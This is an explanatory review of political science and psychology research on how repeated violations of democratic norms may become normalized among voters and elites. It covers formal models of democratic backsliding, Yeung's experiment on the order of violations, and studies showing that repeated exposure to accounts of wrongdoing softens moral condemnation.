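# Normalization of Democratic Norm Violations in Public and Elite Opinion

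## What it means for a norm violation to become normal

Democratic norms are unwritten rules of conduct that help keep political competition fair. In American elections, for example, losing candidates are expected to concede, although no law requires it. Because courts don't enforce these norms, they last only as long as most politicians follow them and other people object when someone does not. Political scientists have asked what happens when leaders break them repeatedly, and whether citizens, journalists, party leaders and even experts come to treat as ordinary what once shocked them. This change is usually called normalization, but people use the word loosely and researchers have used it for several different measures, so the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

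### Democratic norms and constitutional hardball

Much of the current vocabulary comes from political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ziblatt defines a norm as a widely shared, unwritten rule enforced by rewards and punishments. In *The Crisis of American Democracy* (2020), an article in the magazine American Educator, Levitsky and Ziblatt describe two norms as essential to democracy.

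Mutual toleration is the norm of accepting partisan rivals as loyal citizens with an equal right to govern. Conceding a lost election is the plainest example, since a party that regards its opponents as enemies has a reason not to hand them power. Levitsky and Ziblatt add that parties accept defeat only if they feel sure that losing will not ruin them and think they have a reasonable chance of winning later.

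The other is institutional forbearance, which means holding back from the full use of a legal power. The US Constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court, so a president with a majority in Congress could add seats and fill them with allies, but most presidents have not tried.

In *Constitutional Hardball*, the legal scholar Mark Tushnet (2004) named the opposite of forbearance. Constitutional hardball consists of political claims and practices that fall clearly within existing constitutional doctrine but strain against understandings everyone had taken for granted. Its practitioners believe the stakes are very high and a defeat might be permanent. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused to hold a hearing for Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, treat this as a classic case because custom called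 for timely consideration but no law clearly required it. They also point out that because hardball is legal, the dispute stays out of court, which adds to the other side's sense of foul play.

Some defenders of the Senate replied that it had broken no convention because it had stalled many lower-court nominees before. Such disputes are common, and they complicate measurement because someone who sees no violation isn't excusing one. Not every norm is worth keeping, either. Ziblatt says that norms are not inherently democratic, and that the American parties came to tolerate each other partly because white politicians in both kept racial equality off the agenda from the 1870s to the 1960s.

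*How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) defines forbearance as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but obviously violate its spirit. Sean Ingham objects to this definition in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (2025). If all the senators agreed to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, they might violate the spirit of a chamber designed to check majorities, but they would hardly endanger democracy. Ingham would instead define forbearance as avoiding acts of uncertain legitimacy, meaning acts that democracy's rules allow but that citizens do not all know to be allowed. Some citizens protest such an act and others condone it. On this view, much of the damage is that each group then has reason to doubt that the other would resist a real abuse of power.

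### The two beliefs behind a norm

The most widely used general theory of norms is also based on beliefs about other people. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) describes two such beliefs. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other people follow a rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who do not. People who hold both beliefs prefer to comply, but may no longer prefer to if they lose either one. Not paying one's dues is passably excused by the fact that nobody else pays, but people's allegiance to moral rules, such as the rule against murder, does not depend on what others do.

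Bicchieri uses a simple game to show what a norm does, and the game also applies to elections. Two parties each decide whether to concede their defeats or contest them. Without a norm, a party does best by contesting while its rival concedes and worst by conceding while its rival contests. Both therefore contest, though both would be better off if both conceded, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A norm attaches disgrace to contesting, so contesting against a rival who concedes falls from the best of the four outcomes to the third best. Conceding is now the best reply to a rival who concedes, while contesting remains the best reply to a rival who contests, so either pattern sustains itself once established. Politicians could move from conceding to contesting without any change in their values, because they stopped expecting their rivals to comply or their voters to mind.

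Bicchieri distinguishes normative expectations from personal normative beliefs, which are a person's own views of what is right. When the two conflict, she predicts that the expectations will guide behavior. Her earlier book chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, describes a society where bribery is everywhere even though the law forbids it and many people condemn it. People can also wrongly believe that their own views differ from everyone else's, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would.

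The same chapter gives formal conditions for a social norm. A rule counts as a social norm in a population if enough people know it and would prefer to follow it given the right expectations. People follow it only if enough of them actually hold those expectations. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone obeys it, so widespread violation does not by itself show that the norm has died, and a change in expectations could bring it back into use.

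Most citizens will never run for office. They help uphold the norm of conceding a lost election by disapproving of candidates who violate it and punishing them, so the expectations that matter most for them are about how willing other citizens are to object.

### Five changes that share one name

Imagine a candidate for governor who loses three elections in a row, four years apart, and each time refuses to concede despite having no evidence of fraud. The first refusal causes an outcry, but by the third there is very little. Any of five changes, or several at once, could explain the weaker reaction.

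People may privately mind the violation less. In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues asked Americans how far they agreed, on a six-point scale, that accepting election losses peacefully is an important part of democracy. If agreement in the governor's state fell between the first refusal and the third in confidential answers, that would be evidence of weaker private disapproval. It would also help to ask about this candidate's conduct, since people can endorse a principle and excuse a breach of it. These answers would not show why disapproval had weakened. People may have lowered their reference point, the expectation against which they judge an outcome. Or their baseline may have shifted, so that they now compare the third refusal with the second instead of with the concessions of earlier decades. Some supporters may still think that losers should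 concede but have come to believe that the elections were rigged and their candidate didn't lose. Clayton and colleagues also asked whether elections are rigged in favor of the other party, and a similar question would help identify these supporters.

A second possibility is a change in the perceived norm, meaning what a person believes others do and approve of. To measure beliefs about what others do, Clayton and colleagues asked how accurately American politics is described by the statement that presidential candidates accept the outcome even if they narrowly lose. To measure beliefs about what others approve of, a survey could follow *The Enforcement of Political Norms* (Alvarez-Benjumea and Valentim 2024), in which Spanish respondents saw pictures of people in party T-shirts, including one for the radical-right party Vox, and gave both their own judgment and their guess at other people's.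 A pollster in the governor's state might ask how many voters out of 100 think a loser should concede. If the true number stays at 80 while the average guess drops from 75 to 45, the perceived norm has changed without any change in private opinion. Such errors are easy to make because people infer typical behavior from a few selected sources, as Tankard and Paluck note in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*.

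What people say aloud depends on both their private views and the norms they perceive, so a change in perceived norms can change what they say even if their private views stay the same. Voters who approved of the refusals all along may start to say so, and legislators who used to defend the candidate only off the record may do it on television. Until then, their public statements were preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because others would disapprove of the true one. Evidence of the change would include a shrinking gap between anonymous survey answers and answers given to an interviewer in person, and a rise in yard signs and public endorsements. Critics may also go quiet. Vicente Valentim's *Making the Unacceptable Acceptable* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) uses "normalization" for the process by which people come to see conduct as more socially acceptable, after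 which those who had hidden their views feel freer to show them.

Willingness to punish is the part that politicians feel most directly. Voters can desert the candidate, donors can stop giving, and a party can refuse the nomination. Alvarez-Benjumea and Valentim separate direct sanctions, such as confronting someone, from indirect ones, such as gossip or avoidance. They also point out that a norm can hold even if only a small minority punishes anyone, so long as violators attract more punishment than people who comply. Across the three elections, it is therefore more informative to compare what happens to this candidate with what happens to similar losers who concede than to count the people who object.

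The last possibility is that fewer people are paying attention. Editors may give the third refusal a short item on an inside page because everyone expected it. Researchers could measure this decline through the number and placement of stories, online searches and the share of voters who can recall the event. Voters' attention can fall sharply without changing their judgment, since a voter who skipped the story may still condemn the refusal when a pollster asks. Loss of attention also differs from desensitization, a weakening of emotional reaction after repeated exposure, because someone can read every word about the third refusal and feel no anger. Clayton and colleagues measured desensitization through reported anger, anxiety and enthusiasm, and kept the word "normalization" for changes in how people think leaders behave.

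### Voters who disapprove and vote for the candidate anyway

A vote for a norm-breaker is, by itself, poor evidence of normalization. Let *b* be the advantage a voter sees in the candidate's party and policies, and *w* the weight the voter gives to the refusal to concede. The voter supports the candidate when *b* is greater than *w*. Suppose *w* is 3 in all three elections, while *b* rises from 2 in the first to 5 in the third because the voter has come to fear the other party. The voter withholds support in the first election and gives it in the third, though their disapproval has not changed. An observer who looked only at votes would wrongly conclude that the norm was fading, because votes do not show that the voter now has more to lose by defending it.

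*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik 2020) used an experiment to estimate how readily people give up democratic principles for ideology, party loyalty or policy. Respondents chose between candidates, some of whom took positions that violated those principles. Comparing otherwise similar candidates removes much of the ambiguity about why voters support a violator, but not all of it. If partisan feeling hardens over the years, fewer voters are undecided enough for the same level of disapproval to change their vote, so violators lose fewer votes even though disapproval has not fallen. Researchers who want to distinguish weaker disapproval from stronger partisanship have to ask about disapproval as well as the vote.

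A voter who put party first in all three elections shows no normalization either, because the voter's priorities have not changed. A single survey that finds little punishment measures tolerance at that moment but doesn't show whether it was ever different.

### What each kind of study can show

Experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. Clayton and colleagues ran one in October 2020, and 2,151 people completed the first round of treatment. In each of two rounds, participants read 20 of Donald Trump's tweets, ten of which were the same for everybody. Random assignment determined whether a participant's other ten were ordinary or norm-violating, and whether they were about elections. Because the groups differed only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be chance must come from the tweets. The experiment's realism is limited, since forty tweets are little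 exposure compared with years of politics, and even the people who saw only ordinary tweets had been hearing from Trump long before the study.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. This method can track a country's opinion for decades, but it cannot show which individuals' views changed. Suppose 60 of a party's 100 supporters disapprove of refusing to concede. If 20 of those 60 leave the party in disgust, 40 of the remaining 80 disapprove, and the party's disapproval rate falls from 60 to 50 percent even though nobody changed their mind.

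A panel survey would detect this because it interviews the same people repeatedly. But some participants drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. A panel alone also cannot show what caused a change, because much else happens between interviews. Panels and experiments combine well, and Clayton and colleagues embedded an experiment in their panel.

Case studies follow one party, newspaper or country through its records. In the governor's state, a historian could find out which party leaders condemned the first refusal, which of them endorsed the candidate after the third, and what they told colleagues in between. This would establish the order of events and sometimes the motives, which a survey of voters cannot do. The historian would still have to judge what would have happened without the refusals. Valentim, writing about the British riots of 2024, concedes that a single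 case makes it very hard to identify a cause.

Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. They subtract the comparison group's average from the treated group's and divide by the standard deviation. If answers on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a fall of 0.3 points is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. With bell-shaped answers, that would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 40th percentile, a shift too small to notice in one person but one that could matter across an electorate. The unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the size of the effect also depends on who took part. In a group where nearly everyone gives the same answer, the standard deviation is small, so the same 0.3 points would count as a much larger effect.

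## Models of gradual erosion and an experiment on the order of violations

Leaders who weaken democracy from inside government usually do so in steps, and many stay popular throughout. Political scientists call this process democratic backsliding. Each violation may make voters mind the next one less, but two formal models show how leaders could get away with violations even if voters' dislike of them never fades. In these models, leaders either make voters fear something worse or hide what they intend. A leader who relied on fear would start with a shocking violation, while one who relied on concealment would start with a small one. In 2024 the political scientist Eddy Yeung compared the two orders in an experiment.

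### A challenge followed by a retreat

In 2018 Matteo Salvini, leader of Italy's Lega party, fought President Sergio Mattarella over the appointment of a finance minister who had written a plan for leaving the euro. A less controversial figure got the job, and Mattarella stayed well ahead of Salvini in the polls, but Salvini's approval rose by nine points during the clash. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) explains such gains with a model in which voters judge a leader against their expectations.

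The incumbent moves first. He either respects democratic norms (*c* = 0) or challenges them (*c* = 1), for instance by announcing a measure that restricts the rights of some group. After a challenge, he chooses how far to escalate, a number *d* between δ and 1. He carries out the threat in full at *d* = 1 and backs down as far as he can at *d* = δ, though some of the damage remains because δ is greater than zero. Strong courts and legislatures make δ smaller.

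Each citizen has an ideology θ, which is positive if she likes the direction of the incumbent's policies and negative if she dislikes it. Her material utility is

*u* = θ(1 + *cd*) − *cd*.

The first term is her view of the policy, which the incumbent can push further once he has challenged the norms. The second is her dislike of the violation, which is the same for everybody. Citizens with θ above 1 gain more from the policy than they lose from the violation, and Grillo and Prato assume that these citizens are a minority.

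A citizen also feels relief when things turn out better than she expected and disappointment when they turn out worse. Her total utility is

*v* = *u* + η(*u* − *r*),

where *r* is her reference point and η is the weight of relief and disappointment relative to material utility. She supports the incumbent if *v* is at least zero. The reference point is the utility she expects after she has seen the challenge but before she knows how it will end. The mechanism depends on this timing. If citizens fixed their expectations before the incumbent did anything, he could not lower them, and if they formed them only after he had finished, nothing could surprise them.

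### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.5, η is 2, and citizens who see a challenge think there is a 60 percent chance of full escalation and a 40 percent chance of a retreat. The expected escalation is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The 60 percent figure is assumed here, but in the model it follows from what citizens know about the kinds of politician who might hold office.

A citizen with θ = 0 is indifferent to the incumbent's policies. If the incumbent respects the norms, her utility is 0 and she barely supports him. If he challenges them, she expects a utility of −0.8. If he then backs down, she gets −0.5, which is 0.3 better than she expected. Differences from her expectation count double, so *v* = −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and she supports him more firmly than if he had respected the norms. If he instead escalates fully, she gets −1, which is 0.2 worse than she expected, so *v* = −1 − 0.4 =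 −1.4.

After a challenge, a citizen supports the incumbent if θ + (θ − 1)[*d* + η(*d* − *d*₁)] ≥ 0, where *d*₁ is the expected escalation. The table gives the lowest θ that meets this condition for three values of η. The percentages are the incumbent's total support if ideologies are spread evenly from −2 to 2.

| What the incumbent does | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norms | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
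| Challenges, then retreats | 0.33 (42%) | 0.17 (46%) | −0.11 (53%) |
| Challenges, then escalates fully | 0.50 (38%) | 0.55 (36%) | 0.58 (35%) |

With η at 2, the challenge and retreat win over some citizens who mildly dislike the incumbent's policies and would otherwise have opposed him. The remaining damage is 0.5 and the outcome is 0.3 better than citizens feared, so relief outweighs damage only if 0.3 × η is more than 0.5, which requires an η above about 1.67. Below that, as with an η of 1, backing down limits the incumbent's losses but doesn't produce a gain, though he might still accept the loss if he wanted the policy badly enough. An η of 2 is the upper limit of what Grillo and Prato allow in their main analysis when δ is 0.5, so the example shows a strong version of the effect.

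### When the strategy works

Citizens feel relief when an incumbent backs down only if they had reason to fear escalation. In the model, incumbents with extreme views escalate regardless of the polls, others challenge norms and then back down, and the rest don't challenge them. If no incumbent ever escalated, citizens would expect every challenge to end in a retreat, so the retreat would bring no relief. The support threshold would then be 0.33, the same as with η = 0. Grillo and Prato call incumbents who attack institutions to gain popularity "opportunistic authoritarians". When relief matters enough and voters are sufficiently unsure about their leaders, this group includes politicians who personally prefer to keep the norms intact.

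The strategy is therefore most attractive where voters know little about what a leader wants. Grillo and Prato connect this to the weakening of parties, since voters can judge roughly how far a leader will go when the party has a firm program. Salvini had turned a regional party that wanted autonomy for the north into a nationalist one built around himself.

Grillo and Prato predict that political polarization leads to fewer mild episodes and more severe ones, because it reduces both the reward for bluffing and the penalty for carrying out the threat. If ideologies ranged from −4 to 4 instead of −2 to 2, fewer citizens would be close to the point of changing sides. The incumbent would then gain 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.8 from a retreat with η at 2, and lose about 7 points instead of 15 from full escalation.

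Stronger courts can also make challenges more common, because they limit the harm remaining after a retreat and so increase the relief. If δ fell to 0.3 in the example, with the chance of escalation still at 60 percent, the threshold would fall from 0.17 to −0.14, and a retreat would be worthwhile even with η at 1.

As evidence, Grillo and Prato cite several episodes in which a leader's popularity fell after a challenge and recovered after a retreat. In August 2019, Boris Johnson's government suspended the British Parliament for five weeks as the deadline for leaving the European Union approached. Thirty percent of the public supported the suspension and 46 percent opposed it. Johnson's net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson promised to respect the verdict, and by the end of October his net approval was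 +2. In Poland in 2016, the governing Law and Justice party stopped backing a near-total ban on abortion after mass protests. The party's popularity had fallen from about 40 percent to 35, and it recovered to 38, slightly below its earlier level.

These polls fit the model but provide little evidence about the mechanism. Johnson also negotiated a new withdrawal agreement in October 2019, which could have raised his approval by itself. Grillo and Prato chose the episodes to illustrate their prediction, so the episodes provide little evidence about how often a challenge and retreat leave a leader worse off.

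Grillo and Prato also modeled desensitization, and found that it could not explain why leaders so often back down, since a leader facing an increasingly numb public would have every reason to press on. They considered a third possibility, that leaders challenge norms to find out how much voters will tolerate. That would produce retreats, but the leader would retreat because he had discovered strong opposition, so his popularity should fall sharply, and polls do not show this. In Grillo and Prato's own model, a leader can recover in the polls even though the weight citizens put on the violation never changes, so such a recovery, like a vote for a norm-breaker, is poor evidence of normalization.

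The model also covers only a single challenge and its outcome. Grillo and Prato say their results would hold if earlier incumbents' behavior also affected the reference point, but they do not model repeated challenges by the same leader. If a leader always backed down, citizens would presumably come to expect it, and their relief would wear off unless each new threat were more frightening than the last.

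### Small steps that hide a leader's intentions

A different model starts from the fact that voters often can't tell what a reform is for. In 2018 Poland imposed a retirement age of 65 on judges. The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says* (2021) reports a talk in which the political scientist Monika Nalepa used this as her main example. The change removed judges left over from the communist era, which many voters could reasonably want. It also let the ruling party fill the courts with its own people, so either a sincere reformer or an aspiring autocrat might have proposed it.

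*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this uncertainty. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review that Nalepa co-wrote, sets out a simplified version. The incumbent is either an ideologue, who wants extreme policies but no extra power for himself, or a closet autocrat, who wants both. He proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1, which will let him move policy as far as ρ. Voters see the reform but not his type, and decide whether to keep him.

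Suppose voters want policy to move from 0 to 0.4. If they keep the incumbent and his reform moves policy to ρ, they lose the square of the distance between ρ and 0.4, plus a further ρ² if he is a closet autocrat. If they replace him, policy stays at 0 and they lose 0.16. If they think there is a 25 percent chance that he is a closet autocrat, they will tolerate any reform up to 0.64. At that point they expect to lose about 0.06 from the policy and about 0.10 from the risk of autocracy, the same total as if they replaced him. If the chance were 60 percent, the limit would drop to 0.5.

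Chiopris and colleagues are particularly interested in the outcome where both kinds of incumbent propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the reform which kind they have. A closet autocrat would lose office if he proposed more, so he proposes the same reform as an ideologue. In the example, voters who keep him lose about 0.47, roughly three times what they would have lost by replacing him. They will regret the choice, although it was sensible given what they knew.

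Both models explain how people who value democracy can support a leader who damages it, but they differ on whether voters recognize the threat. In Grillo and Prato's model, voters do recognize it, and an alarming first move would help the incumbent by lowering their expectations. In Chiopris and colleagues' model, voters are unsure whether there is a threat, and an alarming first move would reveal the leader's intentions. Nalepa thought that the explanation might depend on the country. In the same talk, according to The Stanford Daily, she said that Poland was not representative, and that in the United States a series of actions had changed the reference point voters use to judge an incumbent.

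There is some direct evidence that uncertainty matters. *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) describes an experiment around the 2019 Polish elections. People with less exposure to democratic rule were more likely to re-elect incumbents who made sweeping changes when they were unsure of the incumbents' intentions.

American voters also seem to overlook early signs of democratic backsliding. In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) compared reactions to a power grab with reactions to what she calls groundwork actions, such as changes in election rules that make a later power grab possible. Respondents saw the groundwork as much less threatening, and comfortable majorities of partisans supported it when their own party was responsible. This fits the idea that voters don't punish small steps, though they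 might also reasonably mind a preparatory step less because the power grab may never come.

### Yeung's experiment on the order of violations

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) asked whether the order of violations affects how soon voters turn against a leader. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about a hypothetical governor of their own state who belonged to their party and agreed with them on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. (Independents got a governor of a randomly chosen party.) The governor then took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a term ends.

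Yeung had ranked the actions beforehand by asking 1,568 other people how much each would harm democracy. They rated a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission, so that the governor's party could control how elections are run, as the most harmful. It was followed by a redistricting plan that gave the party extra seats, rule by executive order, and a ban on rallies by extremists of the opposing party. They were less concerned about a governor who supervised police investigations of politicians, and least concerned about one who barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan nonprofits.

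Each respondent saw one of four sequences, assigned at random. One ordered the violations from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and a third moved back and forth between milder and worse ones. In the control sequence, the governor did six things that were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the state budget.

The main measure was how soon a respondent first voted for recall. Yeung analyzed this using the hazard, the chance that someone who has not yet voted for recall does so after the next action. Compared with the control group, the hazard was 37 percent higher when severity rose, 43 percent higher when it varied irregularly, and 81 percent higher when it fell. The hazard was 32 percent higher when severity fell than when it rose. These percentages are averages, and the differences varied considerably between rounds. After the first action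 alone, 52 percent of those who saw the worst one voted for recall, against 30 percent of those who saw the mildest.

By the sixth round, most of the difference had disappeared. In all three undemocratic sequences, 18 to 19 percent of respondents never voted for recall, compared with 40 percent in the control group. The order therefore affected when people turned against the governor much more than whether they did. The delay could still matter a great deal outside an experiment. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in which an incumbent keeps adding to an electoral advantage until voters can hardly remove him, so a public that reacts two years late may have little chance of voting him out.

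Yeung suggests two reasons why starting with the worst action backfired. People may anchor on the first thing they learn about a governor and interpret everything later in light of it. Or they may keep a running total of offenses and act when it passes some limit, which happens sooner if the governor begins with the worst. A simpler possibility for the first round is that the gap between 52 and 30 percent reflects the difference between the two actions, not their order, since nobody had yet seen a sequence.

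### What the results imply for the two models

The main lesson for Grillo and Prato's model is that it is dangerous for an incumbent to frighten voters who can act while they are still frightened. In the model, citizens decide only after the incumbent has either escalated or backed down. In Yeung's experiment, about half of the respondents voted to remove the governor before any milder action could reassure them.

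That is a problem for a leader who faces the voters early, but it leaves the relief mechanism largely untested. Yeung's governor never withdrew anything, and each milder action added a violation to those already committed, whereas the incumbent in the model threatens something and then does less of it. The main measure also could not have detected forgiveness, because it recorded only the first vote for recall. A respondent who voted to remove the governor in the first round but would have kept him in the fourth still counted as an early recall. Grillo and Prato also predict that popularity will drop after the challenge, so an early drop does not contradict them.

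The slower reaction to rising severity fits Chiopris and colleagues' model, in which a mild first violation reveals less about a leader's intentions. But respondents were about as slow to punish the sporadic sequence, even though it began with rule by executive order, which the public considered the third most harmful of the six actions. The estimated difference in hazard between the two sequences was 4.4 percent, well within the range of chance. Yeung had predicted that rising severity would serve the governor best, and the data did not support this. The safer conclusion is that a governor should avoid opening with the worst action, which is a much weaker claim than that steady escalation fools people. Yeung also didn't vary what respondents believed about the governor's intentions, on which the model depends.

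Yeung says he did not design the experiment to test a particular formal model. The actions also covered a narrow range of severity. On a scale from 0 to 100, the public rated the mildest at 50 and the worst at 68, so the experiment had no contrast like that between a minor rule change and an attempt to overturn an election. Some respondents would have disagreed with the ranking, so a "rising" sequence may not have risen in severity for them.

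Participants also had no real attachment to this governor. Even in the control group, 60 percent voted at some point to remove a governor of their own party who had broken no democratic norm, which suggests that people give up very little by voting for a recall in a survey. The ballot listed no opponent, whereas a voter who wants to punish a real governor usually has to help the other party. Graham and Svolik found in their experiment that few Americans were willing to do that. Yeung's result is better evidence that people notice violations and object to them than of what they would do in an election.

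Yeung also described every action by the governor in neutral language, without the claims about fraud or security that politicians normally use to defend such actions. In Clayton's experiments, these justifications made groundwork actions seem even less threatening.

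## Experiments on repeated exposure to wrongdoing and norm-breaking rhetoric

In the models of Grillo and Prato and of Chiopris and colleagues, leaders get away with violations even though voters' disapproval never weakens. Psychologists have found that people do mind wrongdoing slightly less when they keep hearing about it, though most of the evidence comes from people who read about the same misdeed several times. Political scientists have run related experiments with Donald Trump's tweets. Their clearest finding is that reading his attacks on elections made his supporters trust elections less, which doesn't show that they got used to the attacks.

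### The moral repetition effect

People judge a misdeed less harshly if they have read about it before. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities. Participants read descriptions of wrongdoing, including everyday offenses, business misconduct and the sharing of fake news, and later rated them alongside descriptions they had not seen. They rated the familiar wrongs as less unethical and less deserving of punishment. In two experiments that used headlines about corporate misconduct, the unethicality ratings differed by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

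In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) used a newer and larger set of false headlines and also found that people condemned the falsehoods less after repeated exposure. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results.

### Fifteen days of text messages

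In the early experiments, participants reread the descriptions within minutes. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect survives in daily life, where people are distracted and may not hear about a scandal again for days. They texted American adults five headlines a day for 15 days and asked them to rate how interesting each one was. One headline reported that a flight attendant had slapped a seven-month-old baby for crying.

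On the sixteenth day, 607 participants rated 16 wrongdoings, eight from the text messages and eight new ones. Pillai and colleagues rotated the headlines among randomly assigned groups, so a headline that was new to some participants was familiar to others. All 16 headlines were false, though participants learned this only at the end.

Participants rated the new wrongdoings 80.9 out of 100 for unethicality on average and the repeated ones 79.4. The standardized effect (*dz*) was 0.12, which is the average difference between a person's ratings of repeated and new items divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 55 percent of people judged the repeated wrongdoings more leniently and 45 percent more harshly. The effect was about half as large as in Effron's experiments with similar headlines, and participants still rated the repeated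 wrongdoings as highly unethical.

More repetition led to more leniency, but each further view added less. Participants saw the repeated headlines 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, including the view in the final survey. Unethicality ratings roughly followed a logarithmic curve, falling by 0.80 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the number of views, or about 0.55 points per doubling. The second view therefore lowers the rating as much as the ninth to sixteenth views combined. On this curve, the rating after sixteen views is about 2.2 points lower than after one, and the sixteenth view accounts for only 0.05 points of that drop.

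This may explain why Effron had earlier found a change between the first and second readings but no significant change between the second and the sixth. If political scandals followed the same curve, most of the softening would happen early, and the hundredth report would make almost no difference.

### Less anger or less surprise

Repetition could soften moral judgments by desensitizing people. They feel less angry when they reread the description of a wrong, and less angry people judge less harshly. Familiarity could also make a misdeed seem more common, and people tend to find common behavior more acceptable. In Bicchieri's terms, the change in how common the misdeed seems would be a change in an empirical expectation.

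Pillai and colleagues asked participants how angry each wrongdoing made them and how unusual they found it. They then estimated how much of the drop in unethicality ratings was due to changes in each. For anger, they multiplied the effect of repetition on anger by the strength of the link between anger and unethicality ratings among people who found the act equally unusual. They did the same for unusualness. Reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points of the total drop of about 1.4, and reduced unusualness accounted for 0.25.

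This kind of analysis can't prove causation, because participants might have decided that an act was not so bad and then reported less anger. Effron has stronger evidence that emotion matters, because the moral repetition effect disappeared when he told participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion. His tests of the unusualness explanation gave mixed results, so desensitization is better supported.

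Repetition also made the false headlines more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Participants rated the repeated headlines 51.1 out of 100 for truth and the new ones 47.3. Pillai and colleagues found no sign that people condemned a wrong more severely when they thought it had really happened. In politics, both effects could help a leader who keeps saying that an election was stolen, because some listeners may start to believe it while others become less angry at him for saying it.

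### When other people are outraged

People usually hear about a scandal from several outlets and acquaintances, which suggests to them that others are paying attention. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, argue that this works against desensitization. Repetition dulls people's anger, but it also makes the misdeed seem infamous and therefore worse. Brady and Effron tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people, who read reports of corporate misdeeds from up to three sources.

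Desensitization was usually stronger. The paper's online supplement describes two experiments with British participants. In one, a different news outlet had published each headline about a misdeed, and participants rated repeated misdeeds as 1.9 points less unethical. In the other, different social media users had shared the same headline, and the drop was 3.1 points. Brady and Effron then told participants in another experiment that each repeated misdeed had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' emotions, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

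People can therefore lose their anger at a violation and still condemn it, at least when they know that many others object. Visible protest would then matter more as private anger fades. A leader could also benefit from a quiet public in two ways, because each silent critic spares the leader open criticism and makes the violation seem less infamous to other people.

The social media experiment also tested whether an audience matters. Some participants imagined that their ratings would appear on social media, while others got a reminder that their answers were confidential. Repetition lowered ratings by 3.9 points in the public condition and about 2.3 in the private one, a difference that could be due to chance. Brady and Effron had expected an audience to weaken the moral repetition effect. People evidently did not feel they had to hide their greater leniency, though an imagined audience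 is a poor substitute for a real one.

### Rereading one misdeed and hearing about new ones

The participants in these experiments reread a small set of misdeeds, mostly by companies, and Pillai and colleagues had removed the companies' names. Citizens whose leader breaks norms for years instead keep hearing about new violations, and most already like or dislike the leader.

Reports of new violations also give readers information that repeated reports of the same violation do not. If someone reads ten times that a governor refused to concede and then finds the misdeed less unusual, they have mistaken familiarity for frequency. But someone who reads that ten governors refused has learned that refusing is fairly common, and is right to find the next refusal less unusual. Perceived norms could therefore change much more in politics than they did in Pillai and colleagues' study.

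Ten violations by the same governor give voters more information about him than about politicians in general. Yeung suggests that voters keep a running total of offenses, so each violation may add to the case against him. New violations could therefore make the public harsher, even if repeated reports of an old one make it more lenient.

How repeated exposure would affect anger is less clear. Pillai and colleagues predict that people become desensitized to a wrongdoing even when they read different descriptions of it, and the British experiment with several news outlets supports this. But this does not mean that getting used to one violation makes people less angry about another. A leader's supporters may also feel so little anger at the first violation that repetition could hardly reduce it.

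### Trump's tweets before the 2020 election

The tweet experiment by Clayton and colleagues is closer to ordinary politics, because participants read many different statements by a president they already had opinions about. Participants gave their views in the first of four survey waves, read one round of tweets in the second and another in the third, and gave their views again in the fourth. About 94 percent of the people who read the first round of tweets also completed the fourth wave.

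The researchers selected the tweets by having other people rate 261 of them on whether they followed or departed from the past practice of American presidents. In each round, a third of participants read ten tweets that broke election norms, such as attacks on the integrity of the vote, and another third read ten that broke other norms. The remaining third, the comparison group, read only ordinary tweets.

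The norm-breaking tweets changed average trust in elections by less than 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than about 0.1 in either direction. They found no measurable change in support for democracy or in general tolerance of political violence. One possible exception is that people who read norm-breaking tweets on subjects other than elections agreed slightly more, by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, that ordinary people must sometimes use a little violence to get votes counted correctly.

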